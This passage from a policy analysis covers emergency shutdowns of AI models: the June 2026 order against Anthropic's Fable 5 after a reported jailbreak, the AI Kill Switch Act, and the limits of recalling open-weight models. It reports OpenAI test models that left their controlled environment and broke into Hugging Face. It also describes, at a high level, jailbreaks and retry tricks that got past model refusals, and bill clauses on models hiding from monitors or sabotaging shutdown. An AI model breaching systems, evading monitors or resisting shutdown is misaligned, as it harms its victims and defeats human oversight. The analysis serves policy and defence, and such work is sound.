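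The standard report also contains very little. Developers must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. That may be enough to alert an expert, but hardly enough for anyone to judge whether an attack is still under way. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to demand more information, and staff or outside auditors who can understand it. They doubt that states have the resources to handle national security cases and want them to share what they learn with the federal government.

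Reading the evidence can take days. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion and used AI to analyse it in hours. It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests containing real attack commands. The company then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. A government office that expects to receive such records should have a suitable model ready before the first one arrives.

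Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would distract the people dealing with an incident, the company should first send a simple notice, then supply the details once it has resolved the incident or when officials ask for them. They would reserve the fastest deadlines for the few incidents that need an immediate response from the police or others, and allow more time for cases like the Hugging Face intrusion. Allowing more time is sensible if the intrusion has ended, but a company can be wrong about that. OpenAI thought it had dealt with the problem on 5 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. A company should therefore send a short notice before it is sure that an incident is over.

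## Ordering and carrying out an emergency shutdown

Once a warning reaches someone with the power to act, the remaining response time is spent deciding what to do and doing it. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic did both in little more than a day, after Amazon told officials about a weakness in Anthropic's newest public model. The government had never before forced a company to withdraw an AI model already in wide use. It relied on export-control law, which Congress did not write with chatbots in mind, and politicians have since proposed powers designed for such shutdowns.

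### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

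Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards) and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces what followed to a call on 11 June between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials. The call was about something else, but Jassy mentioned the jailbreak, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

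| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to one of them |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written order |
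| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

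Most accounts of the case include the 90 minutes' notice, but Anthropic has not confirmed it in its own name. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, gives the time the letter arrived but mentions no earlier deadline, and neither does its longer account of 30 June. The figure comes from unnamed sources at or close to the company, who spoke to Axios and to Nolan for *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). They also say the government had given no earlier hint of a national security threat, which is hard to reconcile with the official's description of hours of talks early that Friday. If there was a 90-minute deadline, it expired at 2:30 p.m., and the models stayed available for about seven more hours. Anthropic withdrew them only after it had the order in writing.

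### Legal basis and evidence

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a particular company that it needs an export licence for something that did not require one before. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

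The letter gave two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

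Both grounds are open to challenge. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill now in Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that authority today. The regulation on foreign intelligence services also applies to particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

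S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that handles export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. By contrast, an ordinary licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and denied that it rested on a phone call. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

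The government published neither the order nor its evidence at the time, so most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the far less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

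Officials blame Anthropic. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. This makes some sense, because a jailbreak matters more when the model is more capable, even if the first output it produces is trivial. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

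### Fast, but probably wrong

At most about a day and a half passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the withdrawal. That is fast enough to interrupt a biological project or the months of exploration that usually precede sabotage of a power grid, but too slow to stop an ordinary intrusion. At the speed of the 2025 espionage campaign, an attacker could have broken into a target after Lutnick's letter arrived and before the models went offline.

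Several things made the response faster than it might be next time. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so part of the decision predates the warning. Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to sign. Anthropic disagreed but complied the same evening, and it ran the model on machines that it or its partners controlled.

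The order looks much worse on accuracy. On the public evidence, it was a false alarm or, at best, a response far out of proportion to the finding. Kessler said CAISI produced the government's risk assessments, but Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and Moussouris saw the report at Anthropic's invitation, so neither is disinterested. If the suspicion about the Chinese-linked group was well founded, the government had a much stronger case than it has made in public.

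The government took 18 days to reverse the decision. In that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to a letter quoted in *US lifts export controls on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (Aktan, 2026), the government lifted the order because Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination" with it to address the risks. That explanation leaves open whether the risks had justified the shutdown.

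### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the House of Representatives would replace this kind of improvisation with a dedicated power. Representative Ted Lieu presented it on 23 July (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to the intrusion at Hugging Face. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the case could have influenced the bill's launch but probably not its wording.

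The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. The act would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar means, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that only publishes model weights for download seems to fall outside the definition.

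These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down altogether. The Secretary could order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one;
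- conduct by a model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. That exception could cause trouble, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. The bill requires red-teaming, or adversarial testing, to take place in a controlled environment, which those models had left, but it does not define "other structured testing".

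When a model acts on its own, the word "occurred" still lets the Secretary step in early, as soon as the model hides something from its monitors, because three of the four incidents require no deaths or damage. But the word severely limits action against misuse. Suppose a developer finds a user planning to sabotage a water utility with help from the developer's model. The model is neither hiding anything nor resisting shutdown, and the user has not yet hurt anyone. The only clause that clearly could apply is the one on unintended conduct, and it would apply only after ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. An order at that point would fail the timing condition, though it might still limit further harm.

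Even then, deliberate misuse might not count. The developer did not intend its model to help poison a water supply, so a government lawyer could call the model's conduct unintended. The company's lawyer could reply that the model did what its user asked and that the user caused the deaths. An attacker who had built a service on top of the model might even count as its "operator", and would have intended everything that happened. A bold reading of the loss-of-control clause would also cover a jailbroken model, since such a model pursues a goal its developer never wanted. But the bill's examples, such as a model obtaining its own weights, all concern models that act against instructions. Officials with only hours to act should not have to settle such questions first.

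The bill does address misuse by requiring companies to be able to suspend any account that they or the Secretary identify as likely to break the law. The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures that apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. As drafted, however, the bill would not have authorised the June order, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in testing and no covered incident had occurred. Extending the emergency power to credible risks, and adding deliberate misuse to the list of incidents, would close most of the gap.

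A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must comply in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond, the request is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A model could therefore be offline for a week before anyone had to answer the company's objections. It could be offline much longer before a court ruled, because the order doesn't expire and the bill sets no deadline for the judges.

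### Proposals and existing law

California's proposal comes from a panel of four experts Governor Newsom convened in September. The panel's recommendations, announced on 18 November in the press release Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would give the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Making refusal the trigger is sensible, because a willing developer will usually act faster than any official. But somebody still has to ask the company first and decide how long to wait for an answer, and in June the two sides disagreed afterwards about how much warning there had been. Legislators can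 introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, would require the government to go to court to block a model. The government would have to show that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The "imminent" requirement is poorly suited to slow biological projects, as it was in OpenAI's old rule for calling the police.

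The EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also demand measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about harm on a European scale. The harm only has to be reasonably foreseeable, so the Commission can act before an incident, and the definition is broad enough to include deliberate misuse. But the procedure is slow. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, although the Commission can shorten this period in urgent cases.

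| Power | Trigger | Who must be convinced | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Risk to national security, including diversion to foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department alone | Immediate | Law, but its use on AI models is in dispute |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Company acts as soon as practicable and appeals afterwards | Bill |
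| California's recommendations | Emergency in which a company refuses to act | State officials, who must deem the system dangerous | Immediate | Recommendation |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | After the court agrees | Draft, which Anthropic says it will revise |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the rules, or serious risk on a European scale | European Commission | Usually weeks, faster if urgent | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |

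The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage than the Kill Switch Act. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but the outline gives officials no powers. Bills on kill switches were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and any that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse. For now, an American official who wants a model taken offline immediately can only use the disputed export-control power or phone the developer and ask.

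### How much proof to demand

The right standard of proof depends on how long the shutdown lasts. Suppose that taking a model offline costs its users $100 million a day, and that doing so would certainly prevent an attack that would otherwise cause $10 billion in damage, about as much as NotPetya. The shutdown is worthwhile if

chance that the warning is right × $10 billion > days offline × $100 million.

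A one-day shutdown is justified if the warning has at least a 1% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 7% for a week and 18% for 18 days, the length of the June order. Each threshold would double if the attacker had an even chance of carrying on with another model. The amounts behind these figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Weak evidence can justify a short shutdown, and officials should need better evidence to prolong it.

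It would be better to allow a shutdown order on reasonable suspicion for a day or two, and to require stronger evidence for each extension. None of the American proposals clearly works this way. The Kill Switch Act allows an order only after an incident has happened, and then lets it run indefinitely.

### Switching off a hosted model

Stopping a hosted model is technically straightforward. The developer shuts down the servers that run it or makes them reject requests, and does the same wherever its partners offer the model. For Fable, those places included the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Access ended about four hours and 40 minutes after Lutnick's letter. Anthropic's leaders were also talking to the administration that day, hoping to change its mind, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was technical. In July, with no government involved, OpenAI took even longer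 to begin stopping its own tests after an alert.

A shutdown also can't take back the answers a model has already given an attacker, or stop malicious software already running inside a hospital's network. Attackers can switch to a competitor's model or to a downloaded copy that no order can reach. In June, if Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who had been using the jailbreak could have done the same work that evening with one of several other models.

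Innocent users may find it harder to switch. According to Nolan, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. His point was about dependence on American technology, and he did not describe any harm to patients. A hospital can manage for a week without a model that drafts letters, but it could be in difficulty within minutes if it relied on the model to prioritize emergency patients. A water company that uses a model to watch for intruders could be in difficulty just as quickly, and the shutdown might then help an attacker.

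The Kill Switch Act takes some account of this. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when setting out what companies must be able to do. The requirements could include a way to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Companies would have to tell users about an order as far as practicable, but not before carrying it out. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had an alternative.

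Narrower measures often work as well as a shutdown and cause much less disruption. A developer can suspend a single account if that account is the only problem. It can disable one ability, such as searching software for flaws, while the model goes on answering everything else. Fable 5 now works a little like this, passing requests its classifier blocks to the older Opus 4.8. The developer can also slow the model down, which hinders an attack that depends on thousands of rapid requests but hardly affects someone asking for a recipe.

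A partial order can only be as narrow as the company's own controls allow. Lutnick restricted foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell them apart. If Anthropic had already verified which organisations were American hospitals or utilities, it might have been able to keep them connected. The order's second stage took this approach. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department exempted a list of trusted partners on 26 June, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back. It would have been better to have the list ready on 12 June.

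Drills would reveal such problems before an emergency. CISA's simulated intrusions exposed a difference between two security teams that their written plans might never have revealed. California's panel wants large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The Kill Switch Act would have officials verify compliance after each order but does not require drills. A useful drill would start with a call at three in the morning and measure how long the company takes to find someone with authority, confirm that the order is genuine, reach its cloud partners and move critical customers to a backup. Confirming the order matters because a forged one would be an easy way to cut defenders off from the AI they use.

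### The case against emergency powers

Officials will make mistakes, probably by ordering needless shutdowns, because the public blames them much more readily for an attack they could have stopped than for a shutdown that wasn't needed. Agreed thresholds would help, as they do in nuclear plants. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same. But companies have an interest in a scale that rarely triggers a shutdown, so a government should set the thresholds itself and test the findings independently.

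A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes. In February, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection with the June order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security. Nobody outside the government can rule out either explanation, because the evidence is secret.

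The power also works as a threat. The June executive order on AI set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models before release. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next company take part, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

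The shutdown also hurt defenders. The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable. Trusted organisations used Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software, and they lost it for two weeks while attackers were exploiting severe flaws within days of publication. Moussouris argues that models must be able to help defenders in the way the Amazon report described, or defence will not keep up with attack. Exempting verified defenders from the start would avoid much of this damage, but each exemption adds another account that an attacker could steal.

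Researchers may also stop reporting what they find. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to officials, and three days after the product's launch it was no longer available. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. Rivals, meanwhile, might report too eagerly in order to hurt a competitor. A graduated response would reduce both problems, because people would be less afraid to give a warning that led to a quick test or a narrow restriction, and rivals would gain less from it.

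Anthropic does not oppose such powers in principle. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Kill Switch Act partly fits that description, because it requires proportionate orders, an audit, a report to Congress and a route to court. But it exempts what companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might never see the evidence. Some secrecy is justified while a jailbreak still works, but much less once the developer has fixed it.

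Judges could provide a stronger check without taking weeks. American federal courts can already issue a temporary restraining order in an emergency without first hearing the other side. The order lapses within 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. A shutdown law could copy this, or it could let officials act first and require them to persuade a judge within two days. The second version would not delay the shutdown, and it would have forced the Commerce Department to show its evidence to a judge by the evening of 14 June, more than two weeks before the order ended.

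## Models that cannot be recalled

A shutdown order can make a company stop its own servers, but it cannot withdraw a model that is already on other people's computers. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August. CAISI published its assessment of the model's hacking ability 20 days later, and Anthropic published one 12 days after that. By then, no government could have taken the model offline, whatever the assessments found.

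### Why a recall fails

Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring happen outside the weights, so someone who downloads the model can leave them out. The trained refusals come with the weights, but an attacker can often get past them without retraining the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

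They published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with another Chinese model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got around this by trying again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Asking people to delete their copies would not help much. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them comply. A thousand people would still have it and could make as many more copies as they like, and anyone planning an attack would probably be among them.

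A recall of these models can never be completed, so faster detection or decisions cannot make it meet the timing condition. Officials can still act against the attacker, but with less warning. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run on local hardware, detecting their misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons "has gone out the window". That is true of detection by the developer, but suppliers and targets may still notice signs of misuse.

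### Deciding before release

The last chance to control an open-weight model comes before its weights are published. Some developers leave time for others to test the model first. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). In a preliminary assessment written before the release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found the model significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. The two institutes worked quickly, but if the result had been worrying, they could only have asked Moonshot to wait.

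A release that nobody can undo justifies more caution than one the developer can reverse. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost users $300 million in lost benefits, a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in damage, and the testing would expose a dangerous model half the time. Waiting is worthwhile if

chance that the model is dangerous × ½ × $10 billion > $300 million,

which means a chance above 6%. With a hosted model, the developer might be able to withdraw it after the first tenth of the damage, and the threshold would then be 60%. The amounts are invented, but the tenfold difference comes entirely from the ability to withdraw the model. Testers of an open-weight model also have to judge it with its safeguards removed, since an attacker can use it that way.

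### How far open-weight models trail

Closed models give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Evaluators estimate how much by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate hacking tasks. It also ran them ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table adds estimates from CAISI and from *Open-weight models*, a collection of results by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

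| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | Overall | 4 on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
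| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models generally | Judging photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

For hacking, recent figures put the lag at four to seven months, and it seems longer for complete attacks than for single tasks. AISI treats its results on simulated networks as the weaker evidence, because it has fewer such tests and a model may stall through poor planning instead of poor hacking. The networks also had no defenders. Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), show a similar difference between skills. The model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%), but it was behind at turning flaws into working attacks. Fable 5 had been released two months earlier.

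It is hard to tell whether the gap is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. But Epoch's overall measure rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The October figure for GLM-5.3 comes from different tests from AISI's, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

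Some of the estimates may overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI cautions that developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on 17 tests, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on. AISI probably underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

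A model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. The nine-point gap matters to defenders, who may have a much better model than the attacker. The lag matters more for an attack that needs a particular level of skill, because it determines when everyone can get that skill.

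Price also matters if attackers try repeatedly. A full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though each run would be less likely to succeed.

None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, and AISI says its results cannot be extended to other abilities. The closest evidence is CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. That finding concerns the model's safeguards and doesn't show how much the model knows.

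### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues for treating the lag as time to prepare because the cost of matching a new model's abilities falls quickly. The first model with a new ability may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but Toner writes that a high-end gaming chip can often do the same work a couple of years later. The level of ability needed to help a novice hack a power grid stays fixed, so as costs fall, a government would have to watch more and more people. She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. Controls meant to be permanent would become more intrusive and less effective.

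Her suggestions for using the interval, which she offers only as a sketch, include helping infrastructure companies rework their security, building AI tools for defence and stockpiling protective equipment. She also wants to lengthen the interval, either by delaying open releases or by predicting dangerous abilities before the first closed model has them. Preparation succeeds if

time needed to prepare < warning before a closed model has the ability + lag before an open one matches it.

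If water utilities need 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment and open models trail the most capable models by six months, someone has to foresee the danger a year before any model poses it. Medical preparations can take just as long. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally quickly, but they still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, which is longer than every lag in the table.

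The best example of deliberately giving defenders a head start is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues say the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. They say this head start ended when GLM-5.3's weights were released, less than five months after the announcement. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, so defenders may have kept some of their advantage. AISI warns that its own figures for how far open models lag behind closed ones do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump.

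But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix. In October 2026, Epoch tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The test was controlled and harmed nobody, but slow delivery had given attackers an opening even though the defenders had done the difficult part by finding and fixing the flaws. Delivering fixes faster would be a cheap way to make better use of the buffer.

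Other repairs are harder. Quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI points out that hospitals can't match a ransomware gang's ability to change tactics in a week. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several new dangers might arrive together. These are good reasons to delay the riskiest open releases as well as prepare for them. Bernardi and colleagues likewise see adaptation as a complement to limits on capabilities.

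### Stolen weights

If someone steals a closed model's weights and releases them, the lag between closed and open models disappears. Something close to this happened to Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers in late February, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept spreading. LLaMA was no use for a mass attack, but a leak of a current frontier model could give everyone the dangerous ability before defenders had begun to prepare.

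If a thief keeps the weights secret, as an intelligence service probably would, fewer people can misuse the model, but others may not know the thief has it. The American state laws require a report only once someone has been hurt, so officials could learn of the theft too late to prepare.

A developer can still stop the theft of a model if it acts before the copying finishes. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running GLM-5.3. Copying a file that large takes about 29 minutes at one gigabit per second, far less than the hours OpenAI needed in July to begin stopping its tests. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes two days. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. They work less well against an employee who can walk out with a disk.

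Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was an unauthorised distillation of two American models. Z.ai, its developer, did not respond to a request for comment. A White House memorandum of April 2026 played down such copies, saying they fall short of the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of the earlier GLM 5.1. If Lebovic is right, stopping large-scale distillation is one of the more useful ways to lengthen the buffer.

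### Developers abroad and the controls that remain

Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The US government could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 but has no such authority over Z.ai. Even in the United States, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models reportedly does not cover open ones. Hedlin wants the country to make safer open models a national priority. That could win over legitimate users, but an attacker would still choose whichever model had the weakest safeguards.

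Cooperation with China is therefore worth trying, although it would probably take years. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue write about whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by groups such as terrorists. Both countries have a reason to coordinate, since a terrorist could use a Chinese model against either. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that Chinese developers will hold back weights for safety reasons, at least briefly.

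Cloud providers can still cut off a suspect who rents their computers, and few people own a machine that can run GLM-5.3. But this control weakens with time because smaller models catch up. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. A dangerous ability might reach rented servers about six months after the first closed model has it, and home computers about six months after that.

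Export controls on chips have a similar weakness. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone who wants eight chips in a basement, but realistic for limiting who can build the enormous clusters that train frontier models. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) also concludes that they can work only at the right chokepoints. Chip controls may delay the next dangerous open model, but they can't remove one that has already been released.

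An attacker needs more than a model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders whichever model the customer used, and police can arrest a suspect and search the suspect's computer, which may hold a record of requests that the developer never saw. These controls are most useful against biological and chemical attacks. Stopping a cyberattack depends almost entirely on the target's own security and on finding the person responsible.

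### Safeguards that survive modification

A developer could also try to leave the dangerous ability out of the weights. Early attempts to make trained refusals permanent did badly. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in December 2024 that small changes to the attack defeated two of the leading techniques.

Removing dangerous material before training works better than adding safeguards afterward. For *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of models' training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it along with a question,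 and an attacker with the right scientific papers could supply it too.

The models in the experiment were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and a larger one might infer more of what the filter removed. Filtering is still a reasonable precaution for biology, where a developer can omit a narrow body of knowledge without making the model useless to most people. It looks much less promising for hacking, because attacking software requires largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

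### The case for open weights

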